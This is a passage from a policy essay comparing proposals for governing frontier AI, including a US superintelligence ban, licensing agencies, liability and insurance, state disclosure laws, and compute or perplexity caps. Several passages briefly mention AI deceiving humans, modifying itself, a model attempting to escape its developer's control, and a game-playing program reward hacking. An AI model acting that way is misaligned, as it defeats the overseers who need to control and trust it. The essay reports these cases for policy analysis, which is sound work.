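The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covered systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks.

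The bill would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such traits, and a system with any one of them would be banned. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions others, including helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for internal use.

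*Reason* objects that this would outlaw models already in use. The sponsors said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". The objection is serious because, if it is right, a ban on a future machine would also require developers to change or shut down current ones. Under the sponsors' summary, the agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a developer might be able to keep a model by altering it. But someone would have to decide how much deception or acceleration was too much, so the precursor ban, though it applies to everyone, is closer to a standard than to a bright-line rule.

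The temporary pause is much more precise. It would stop work on "advanced" AI, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations, the same threshold the EU uses. Congress would therefore decide what counts as advanced, at least at first. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

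After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Developers would have to submit plans before they started work and get final approval before public deployment. The department, advised by a board of experts, would monitor frontier models at every stage and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. It would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence elsewhere.

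Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a developer who ignored an obvious risk that a model had a banned trait could be guilty without intending it to have one.

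Even this ban may not be universal. The sponsors' summary applies it to any "person or entity", but American courts usually presume that "person" in a statute excludes the federal government, so the ban might not bind the Pentagon unless the law makes that clear. It also would not directly bind developers abroad, for whom the sponsors rely on diplomacy and export controls.

The bill's combination of an agency and a ban has divided people who want AI regulation. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who called for an AI agency at the same 2023 hearing as Altman, likes the proposed agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he opposes a permanent ban that applies only in the United States.

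In November 2026 Casar proposed a narrower plan for the next House, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. He suggested that it might attract Republican votes. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he referred to the September bill. Reason found that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it. In principle, a bill confined to this ban could do without a new department, but somebody would still have to examine a company's research and decide when AI was helping too much. METR's estimate shows the difficulty, since reasonable people could disagree about whether doubling the pace of research counts as "greatly" accelerating it.

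### How quickly an agency can act

Critics often complain that agencies are slow, and in the United States the law is partly responsible. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency must normally publish a proposal in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, before issuing a binding rule. It must then let the public comment in writing, consider the comments, and publish the final rule with an explanation of its basis and purpose. The rule usually cannot take effect until at least 30 days after it is published.

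Later requirements added time. A 1993 executive order recommends a comment period of at least 60 days in most cases. It also gives the White House up to 90 days to review a significant rule before the agency proposes it, and up to 90 more before the agency makes it final. A 1996 law generally adds a 60-day delay so that Congress can consider blocking major rules, such as those that affect the economy by $100 million a year. With both reviews lasting the full 90 days, these steps would take 300 days even if officials wrote the rule and answered every comment instantly.

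In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 federal rules and found that they had taken about four years on average to complete. The slowest took nearly 14. Agencies spend part of that time preparing for lawsuits, because a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important problem or failed to explain its decision. Four years is a long time in AI because training methods improve quickly.

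Agencies can issue some rules without public comment. The 1946 Act exempts military and foreign affairs functions. It also exempts policy statements and interpretations of existing law, but these cannot create new binding duties. For other rules, an agency can claim "good cause" if public comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. A GAO study found that agencies published about 35 per cent of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without first proposing them for comment. But courts read the good-cause exception narrowly, and an agency that had known about a growing danger for two years would have trouble showing that it was an emergency.

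Congress can write a faster procedure into a particular law. The attorney general can temporarily ban a new recreational drug after 30 days' notice, to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration can issue an emergency standard that takes effect immediately if workers face grave danger, but is supposed to replace it within six months. In November 2021 the agency used this power to require large employers to have their staff vaccinated against Covid-19 or tested regularly. The Supreme Court blocked the requirement two months later, holding that Congress had not clearly given a workplace regulator such broad authority over public health.

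Licensing avoids some of the delay, because deciding on one application, unlike making a rule, does not normally require public comment. Companies must also wait for a licence before they begin an activity, whereas without licensing they can carry on while officials write the rule needed to stop it.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act depends on this effect. If the new department took four years to write its rules, the pause would last at least four years. That might suit people who fear superintelligence, but it would also delay some of the "medical breakthroughs" that Casar hopes AI will bring. Because the department must also be fully staffed before the pause can end, a president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or try to shorten it by declaring a small staff complete.

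A fast AI agency would need the power to halt a training run or a deployment immediately for a limited period, with court review afterwards. It would need regular reports from companies during training, so that officials already knew about a model before an emergency, and enough specialists to assess those reports within days. Congress would also have to define the emergency power clearly. Since 2024 the Supreme Court has required judges to decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation. An agency that read a vague law broadly to stop a dangerous model could lose in court, and the company could then resume its work.

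## Positions that combine or avoid the two

### Courts and existing law

Some opponents of new regulation think AI requires neither a ban nor an agency, because courts can already apply the general law of fraud, contract and injury to how people use it. In *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson describes how people marvelled at the printing press, comic books, video games and the internet, then began to fear them, and then legislated. He argues that large companies shape the resulting laws, that legislators cannot know enough to write them well, and that officials revise them too slowly. For example, when Mississippi required social media platforms to verify their users' ages, Bluesky, a small competitor, stopped operating in the state.

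Dickinson would let judges develop the law one dispute at a time. He values old general duties, such as the duty not to injure others carelessly, because they bind everyone, "politically favored or not". He thinks new legislation should be rare, modest and general. His position is close to Hayek's ideal of law, except that Hayek distrusted words like "reasonable", which judges can hardly avoid when deciding injury cases.

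John Cochrane would also wait to regulate AI. In the Cato Institute's 2026 podcast *AI Must We Act Now*, he said that anyone who wants to regulate it should first identify a market failure, show that regulation would fix it, and consider how the regulation itself could fail. He said that no regulator told Orville Wright how to set his flaps, and that people made flying safer by fixing problems as they appeared. He particularly opposes making companies get approval before they release a model. He expects that officials would use this power for censorship, and that one of the first things they would ask a model is who really won the 2020 election.

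Most of that interview was about jobs, which change slowly enough for a government to watch and respond. Early air crashes killed the people on board, and everyone else learned from them. Cochrane's argument is much weaker for a hazard whose first accident could be catastrophic.

There is also a well-known market failure of the kind he asks for. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), by the economist Steven Shavell, finds that the choice between lawsuits and safety regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether those who cause harm could pay for it, whether anyone would sue them, and how much each system costs to run. Knowledge of the risk favours liability for advanced AI, since developers know their models better than officials do. Cost may favour it too, because courts act only after an injury while inspectors need salaries every year. The other two considerations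 favour regulation. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that American courts have become less willing to hear claims about intangible or merely probable harms, and that arbitration clauses keep many consumers out of court.

Firms' inability to pay for all the harm they cause matters most. If a firm worth $50 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the firm's own expected loss is only $50 million. If it could halve the risk by spending $200 million a year on safety, that would spare the public $500 million of expected harm but save the firm only $25 million, so a firm that cares only about its own money won't do it.

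A much larger company could pay more of the damages, but its market value depends mostly on the profits investors expect it to make. After a catastrophe, investors might expect very little profit, and most of that value would be gone when victims needed compensation.

A common reply is strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* argues that courts should treat advanced AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping wild animals, where strict liability already applies. Judges would then not have to decide what counts as reasonable care. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that lawyers have struggled to define reasonable care in software development, and that most software contracts disclaim liability anyway.

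But strict liability doesn't give the firm any more money, and it can weaken the incentive to be careful. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) proved that a firm unable to pay in full may take more care under a negligence rule. Suppose the measure that halves the risk costs $40 million instead of $200 million. Under strict liability it still saves the firm only $25 million, so the firm doesn't buy it. Under negligence, if courts regard the measure as reasonable care, buying it frees the firm from liability, so the firm spends $40 million to avoid an expected loss of $50 million. Neither rule would make the firm spend more than $50 million, however much harm the extra spending would prevent.

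Compulsory insurance is a better answer, at least in theory. Full cover would cost the firm about $1 billion a year, and it would not buy this voluntarily, because 95 per cent of the premium would pay for losses it could otherwise leave to its victims. If the law required the insurance, the firm would have reason to buy the $200 million safety measure, which would cut its premium by $500 million. This works only if the insurer can see how careful the firm is. Shavell gives the example of a nuclear plant whose insurer cannot tell how well it trains its operators. The plant then has less reason to train them well, because the insurer will pay for an accident and the premium stays the same however well it trains them.

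The insurer would also need $1 trillion. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government provide the cover and charge developers a fee that rises with the risk they create. The government would estimate that risk by surveying experts, including the developers, with a scoring method designed to reward honest answers. Another proposal, published by the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2025), would make the leading AI companies jointly liable for whatever one of them could not pay, which would give them a reason to watch each other. But five such companies worth $50 billion each could together pay only a quarter of $1 trillion in damage.

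LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for some uses, and larger punitive damages for uninsurable risks. Punitive damages are payments beyond the harm done, and courts could impose them for small accidents that a firm would survive. If 100 small accidents happened for every trillion-dollar catastrophe with the same cause, a court could add $10 billion to the damages for each small one. The firm would then face the full expected cost of the catastrophe even if none had occurred. This approach works only if small accidents come first, and judges would have to estimate how close each had come to something worse.

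*Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* objects that wider liability would make people pay for some of their insurance twice, once through their own policies and again through higher prices for AI products. This objection is strongest for ordinary injuries, which health and life insurance already cover.

Bronwyn Howell defends after-the-fact remedies on different grounds in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Howell argues that no regulator can prevent an outcome nobody can foresee, so some harm is inevitable and governments should concentrate on redress and insurance. This is persuasive for harms that victims can recover from, but as Noema admits, nobody could sue over human extinction.

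Shavell did not think courts were enough, and his 1983 paper concluded that the law should directly constrain activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, he showed that using both is generally better than using either alone, because regulators know too little about the risk and firms often escape paying for the harm.

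### Principles that harden into rules

Schuett and colleagues accept that regulators know too little, and they design their proposal around that problem. They recommend that the law begin with broad principles, such as a duty to keep the risks of frontier AI at an acceptable level, and that regulators and independent experts closely monitor how each company meets them. They also recommend that governments urgently hire and train people who can do this monitoring. As good practices emerge, officials would turn them into specific rules.

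Before releasing a new model, a developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the model is safe enough. Regulators could demand changes, and some might work permanently in the developer's offices. If regulators reviewing these cases noticed that one kind of test kept revealing dangerous abilities that other tests had missed, they could require every developer to run it.

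Some duties could be specific from the start. Schuett and colleagues think the law can already list what developers must report about their models. They would also borrow from existing technical standards to write fairly specific requirements for marking AI-generated material. They would leave the rules on preventing misuse more open, because the best methods keep changing. The law might require that a model resist attempts to defeat its safeguards without specifying how the developer should do this.

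The proposal rests on seven assumptions about frontier AI.

| Assumption | What it implies |
|---|---|
| The risks are poorly understood and change quickly | The law should be easy to adapt, and officials need discretion |
| Many safety practices are new | A detailed rule could miss the danger and still block useful work |
| Developers are best placed to improve those practices | They should have some freedom in how they meet a principle |
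| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Outsiders must supervise them closely |
| Regulators lack expertise and information | Developers should have to work out safety measures and explain them |
| Regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules | Officials should begin by reviewing practices |
| Developers can cope with legal uncertainty | A vague duty is bearable for a few rich companies |

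Schuett and colleagues say that if some of these assumptions are wrong, a system with more rules might be better, such as one that lists forbidden abilities or limits the computation used in training. They concede that misaligned incentives could count for or against their approach, since a company that cannot be trusted to follow a principle might also find ways around a rule.

The most disputable assumption is that officials can judge safety measures they could not have designed. Often they can, as when a building inspector finds a fault in plans that only an architect could have drawn. But the inspector knows what makes buildings collapse, whereas MIRI doubts that anyone could recognise a sound safety case for a superintelligence. Schuett and colleagues address the general problem by suggesting that regulators consult independent specialists until they have enough of their own, but this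 helps only when someone has the expertise.

The principles may also never harden into rules. American nuclear regulation developed in the opposite order, starting with concrete rules from in-house experts and adding broader principles later. An AI regulator that started with principles would still have to go through a slow process to make each rule, and companies used to choosing their own methods would have a reason to resist. A legislature could reduce this risk by giving the regulator a deadline, or by writing a default rule that takes effect if the regulator misses it.

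### Building knowledge before imposing duties

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, of the legal research institute LawAI, would delay even broad safety duties. Their paper *Radical Optionality* (2026) argues that governments should avoid heavy regulation of AI for now and spend whatever is necessary to become able to regulate it well. They assume there is a real possibility that AI will change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and that this could happen within ten years. They also assume that nobody knows what its dangers will be, that governments will eventually have to oversee it, and that preparing takes years.

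They distrust early rules because lawmakers are bad at predicting technology and seldom repeal laws. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost immediately.

Their programme is mainly about information. Companies would publish their safety policies and report more sensitive details, such as test results, to the government in confidence. Employees could tell officials about a serious danger without losing their jobs, even if nobody had broken the law. Governments would test models, help companies protect them from theft, and recruit far more experts. Independent auditors would then judge whether a company's safety policy was adequate and whether the company followed it.

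"Radical" refers to the spending that Winter and Bullock propose. They think a measure with a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing would still be worth paying for, given what is at stake, but they would be much more careful about burdening companies. They say a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send the government one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

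The economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposes a national register of advanced AI models in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026). A developer would have to register its most advanced models before selling access to them in the country. It would tell the government how much computation and data it had used, what tests it had run, and what it knew about the models' abilities and risks. The models would not have to pass any test. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, just as employers check that a new recruit may legally work, and would face penalties if they did not. The government could stop the sale of a dangerous model by suspending its registration.

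In a shorter article, Bullock (2026) anticipates the libertarian objection that giving the government a hammer may lead its agencies to "start hallucinating nails". He admits he can't rule this out, but replies that the public may suddenly demand regulation anyway, and companies would then be better off with officials who understood the technology. He and Winter also think that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that powers to collect information are harder to abuse than powers to command. Their argument supports confidential reports, but Hadfield's register gives officials more than information, because they could suspend a model's registration or threaten to do so.

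For people who fear a sudden catastrophe, the greater problem is that a government might understand the danger but be unable to stop it. Winter and Bullock note that Congress enacted only 27 bills in 2023, so a law might come long after a warning. Yet they deliberately leave wider emergency powers out of their programme, citing the government's dispute with Anthropic. They say officials in that dispute appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish an American company over a contract negotiation.

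Winter and Bullock's answer is partly to write conditional rules now, which would take effect only if a specified event occurred. A law might say, for example, that if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, its developer must stop offering it to the public. This would save time in an emergency, but lawmakers would have to choose the trigger years ahead, and Winter and Bullock think governments are bad at that kind of prediction. They acknowledge that preparation may at some point stop being sufficient, but nothing in their programme guarantees that a government would recognise this soon enough.

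Some of the programme already exists. The UK and the United States have government bodies that test advanced models, and several jurisdictions require companies to disclose information. But when Winter and Bullock published their essay in April 2026, the main US federal proposals for protecting AI whistleblowers and requiring evaluations were still bills.

### Duties in statute, with outside checks

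California, New York, Illinois and the EU have taken a middle course, putting some duties in statute without requiring a licence to train or release a model. California did so after its governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter AI safety bill, in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach in which companies would disclose more, outsiders would test their claims, and developers would report harmful incidents. It added that existing agencies, without new powers over AI, might be able to deal with many of the problems these measures uncovered.

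The three state laws are similar. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) compares their main provisions. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, with most duties only for those with annual revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
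| What it requires | A published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, and protection for whistleblowers | A published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours | Duties similar to the other states', plus a yearly independent audit | Model evaluations, reduction of serious risks, cybersecurity, and reports of serious incidents |
| Who checks | The state's emergency office receives reports, and the attorney general can sue | An office in the financial regulator oversees developers, and the attorney general can sue | Independent auditors | The European Commission's AI Office |
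| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Duties in force since August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine since August 2026 |

California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $50 billion, the EU's maximum would be $1.5 billion. California's maximum for one violation would be 0.002 per cent of that company's turnover, so the California law must rely mostly on the company's concern for its reputation.

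The EU's AI Office can demand information and order developers to reduce serious risks, while the state laws mainly require companies to disclose what they are doing. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, defined as a material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The state can fine a company for violating its framework, but the company writes the framework and can weaken it if it publishes the new version within 30 days and explains the change.

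Critics can therefore rightly object that a developer could promise very little, keep its promise, and comply with the law while building something extremely dangerous. Winter and Bullock argue that disclosure is cheap and that any stricter law would benefit from what governments learn. Disclosure could also help courts define "reasonable care", because if most leading developers publish the precautions they take, a judge can compare a careless developer with them. But none of this stops a company from going ahead with a dangerous model before anyone has been hurt.

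Whistleblowers and incident reports are supposed to reveal what companies would rather not publish, but the laws on both also have gaps. SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing catastrophic risks, so an engineer who noticed a danger in someone else's project might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. In the EU, an incident counts as serious only if it leads to a listed harm, such as death, serious damage to property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that legislators wrote this definition for finished AI systems and never adapted it to the models underneath them. A model's failed attempt to escape its developer's control might not meet the definition because it hurt nobody, even though regulators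 would badly want to know about it.

The audits in Illinois are a partial answer, since an outsider can compare what a company does with what it has said. But an auditor who checks only whether a company follows its own policy would approve a weak policy as long as the company followed it. Winter and Bullock want auditors to judge whether the policy is good enough, which requires some agreement about what would be good enough. Regulators would face the same problem in reading a safety case.

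The state laws also depend on Congress not overriding them. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a measure that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Winter and Bullock opposed the measure because it would have removed the states' rules without replacing them with federal ones.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed federal duties that go much further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines a law that would require frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block a risky training run. A company that built a model much stronger than its predecessors would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general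 pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026).

Sacks's charge deserves some weight, because a rich company can afford evaluators and delays more easily than a new competitor can. But a mandatory wait would also hold back Anthropic, just when using its new model would be most valuable. The number of days would be a bright line, but somebody would still have to decide when a model was "much stronger" and when a training run was too risky to allow. Those decisions require officials with the access and skill to examine models before release, so Amodei's plan would need at least part of the agency that the state laws do without.

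## Whether a rule can be written in advance and stay on target

Writing a precise rule takes a lot of work, which is worthwhile only if the rule settles enough cases. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Louis Kaplow (1992) argued that rules and standards differ mainly in whether the law's requirements are worked out before or after people act. Rules take more work to write because lawmakers have to settle the details in advance, while standards take more work to apply because people have to predict what a court will decide and the court then has to decide it.

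Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 per case to apply, while a standard costs 10 to write and 4 per case to apply. With *n* cases, the rule costs 100 + *n* and the standard costs 10 + 4*n*, so the rule is cheaper only if there are more than 30 cases.

| Number of cases | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 105 | 30 |
| 30 | 130 | 130 |
| 100 | 200 | 410 |

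Whether a rule costs less than a standard depends on the number of cases, so a rule could cost less even though only a handful of companies train frontier AI models. If five developers each made four decisions a year that the law had to judge, there would be 20 cases a year, and the rule would break even after 18 months. The assumed cost of 4 per case under a standard may also be too low, because a rich developer that alone knows what a precaution would cost has good reason to argue about whether that precaution is reasonable. If such arguments raised the cost to 13 per case, the rule would cost less from the eighth case onwards.

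The rule also has to last. Over three years, at 20 cases a year, a rule that stayed right would cost 160 and the standard would cost 250. If lawmakers had to rewrite the rule at the start of every year, it would cost 360.

### When one mistake is catastrophic

The risk of catastrophe makes these savings almost irrelevant. Suppose that letting one dangerous model through costs 1 million on the same scale. Over 10 cases, the standard costs 60 less than the rule to write and apply, so it is worth choosing only if it adds less than 6 in 100,000 to the overall chance of letting a dangerous model through.

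The choice then depends mainly on which method makes fewer fatal mistakes. Suppose legislators have a 10 per cent chance of setting a limit so high that dangerous models fall under it, while an official who examines each model has a 1 per cent chance of missing the danger in any one of them. After 10 dangerous models, the official has about a 10 per cent chance of having missed at least one, and after 20, about 18 per cent. The official therefore starts with an advantage but loses it as cases accumulate. With superintelligence, the official may never have an advantage, if MIRI is right that nobody could recognise a safe system. These figures assume that the official's mistakes are independent, which they would not be if every examination relied on the same faulty test.

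The limit should also depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If missing a dangerous model does 1,000 times as much harm as stopping a harmless one, lawmakers should forbid any model with more than about a 1-in-1,000 chance of being dangerous. Most models near that limit would be harmless. Scher and colleagues reason similarly when they set their thresholds far below any level they know to be dangerous.

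A judgement made after a catastrophe would come too late, so the realistic choice is between a number lawmakers pick years ahead and a licensing decision officials make weeks or months ahead.

### How a proxy drifts

A numerical limit set years in advance usually applies to a proxy for the danger, and the proxy can come to track the danger less closely. LawAI's article *The Governance Misspecification Problem* compares this with a problem in training AI. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points, because points were easier to measure than its place in the race. The program got its best scores by driving in circles to collect the same bonuses repeatedly, and it never finished the race.

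Laws can fail in a similar way. In 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars. Its definition of an autonomous vehicle also covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, so the legislature had to repeal the law and write another. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, by contrast, was too narrow. It forbade the United States and the Soviet Union to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed a missile that could evade American early-warning systems. The missile would enter an orbital path but come down before completing a circuit, so it was never technically in orbit and the treaty allowed it. The Soviet Union agreed to a better-worded ban in 1979.

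Unlike those laws, which were badly drafted from the start, American controls on exporting supercomputers worked at first and then became outdated. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as a machine that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Foreign manufacturers soon sold machines that fast, so the limit was hurting American companies without keeping powerful computers away from weapons designers. The government raised the limit six times, including three times in 2000, when it reached 85,000 million. The limit had grown 436-fold in nine years, nearly doubling every year. By then buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no limit on single machines would have worked, but the government kept this kind of limit until 2006.

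Companies can also design products to fit just inside a limit. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply and sold the new versions there. The department took a year to prohibit those too, and it waived the usual 30-day wait for the new rule to take effect. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that she would control any chip redesigned around the new limit "the very next day."

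*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends using fewer proxies, stating a law's purpose in its text, regularly reviewing whether the law still serves that purpose, and letting agencies update it quickly. These remedies are sensible, but they restore some of the discretion that a fixed rule was meant to remove. A judge who interprets a limit according to its purpose has more freedom than one who only checks a number, and an agency that can change a limit quickly can loosen it as well as tighten it.

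### What happens to a limit on computation

A fixed limit on the computation used in training becomes a worse guide to which models are dangerous, for two reasons. Chips get cheaper, so more people can afford to train a model at the limit. Training methods also improve, so models below the limit become more capable. The law can then burden developers whose models are no longer remarkable while missing smaller models that are now dangerous.

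Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. If so, after two years a fixed cap would allow models with abilities that once took nine times the cap's computation. After one year, a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would allow a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. After two years, the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> would miss models as capable as those that once took 9 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is close to California's threshold.

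The threefold rate is uncertain. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* reports that the cost of training a basic image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a 200-fold drop. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every two years, cheaper chips would account for a factor of four. Better methods would account for the remaining factor of 50, or about 2.7 a year. Over two years, that is a factor of about seven, compared with nine at the threefold rate.

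Classifying images is much simpler than what today's models do, and efficiency may have improved faster since 2021. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks that more efficient use of computation is a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. The estimate of threefold a year is therefore more likely too low than too high. If the true rate is now fivefold, then after two years a fixed cap on computation would allow models that once needed 25 times the cap.

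Lawmakers could allow for drift by writing a schedule into the statute, such as a cap that falls by two-thirds every year, which could be applied without discretion. But if methods improved fivefold a year, the cap would be 2.8 times too high after two years and 7.7 times too high after four. A schedule slows the drift but doesn't remove it, and somebody still has to notice when the forecast behind it is wrong.

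### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limiting a measure that tracks a model's ability more closely than computation does. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from training a model to predict a very large body of text. He wanted developers to compare models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A model that gave every correct next word a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and if the probability were one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss.

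overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the company's figures. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity has fallen from about 2.7 to 2.1, and the next range is close to 2.

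A limit on perplexity would fix one weakness of a limit on computation. If a developer finds a way to reach the same perplexity with a tenth of the computation, the new model can fall below a computation limit, but a perplexity limit would apply to it just as before. Pachocki proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until people could understand and monitor AI well enough.

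Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. They called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and wanted proof of adequate safeguards before any laboratory passed a threshold. They did not say where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that did not comply. So far they have proposed a promise among companies rather than a law.

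Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the disclosure, published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. Perplexity measures only pretraining. Reinforcement learning comes later, when developers reward a model for good results in tasks such as writing code or solving scientific problems.

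The later stage can have a large effect. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica adds that reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems, so a cap that encouraged more of it might make models less safe. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A perplexity cap at GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and that the speedup roughly coincided with a growing focus on reinforcement learning.

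Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, examined how much progress might continue under a cap. He estimated how the scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, on Epoch AI's index depended on perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52 per cent of the progress would have continued, with a margin of error from 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result also holds for the leading closed models.

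The leak might be worse than that. The developers of the models Ivanov studied were free to improve pretraining as well, whereas a cap would lead them to put all their effort into later training. An average can also hide sudden jumps. OpenAI released o3 about 11 months after GPT-4o, and it scored 22 points higher, which is more than three years of progress at Ivanov's rate.

Pachocki acknowledged that comparing laboratories is also a problem. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's explanation that each laboratory measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Some of this looks fixable. Ivanov corrected for differences in how models divide text into pieces, and the results were about the same whether the models predicted code or web pages. An outside body could test every laboratory's models on the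 same secret text, but the laboratories would have to give it access.

Deliberate cheating is harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would comply with any cap. That trick would fool nobody, but subtler ones might work, and someone would then have to judge whether a developer had deliberately worsened a model's score.

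Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be good, though not as good as other ways of slowing AI. They think it would be harder to game than a requirement to write a convincing safety case, because it uses a definite number. That seems right. A cap that halved the speed of progress would double the time available for safety research, but it would be a poor substitute for a ban if a single dangerous model could cause a catastrophe.

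### Evidence that simple rules can work

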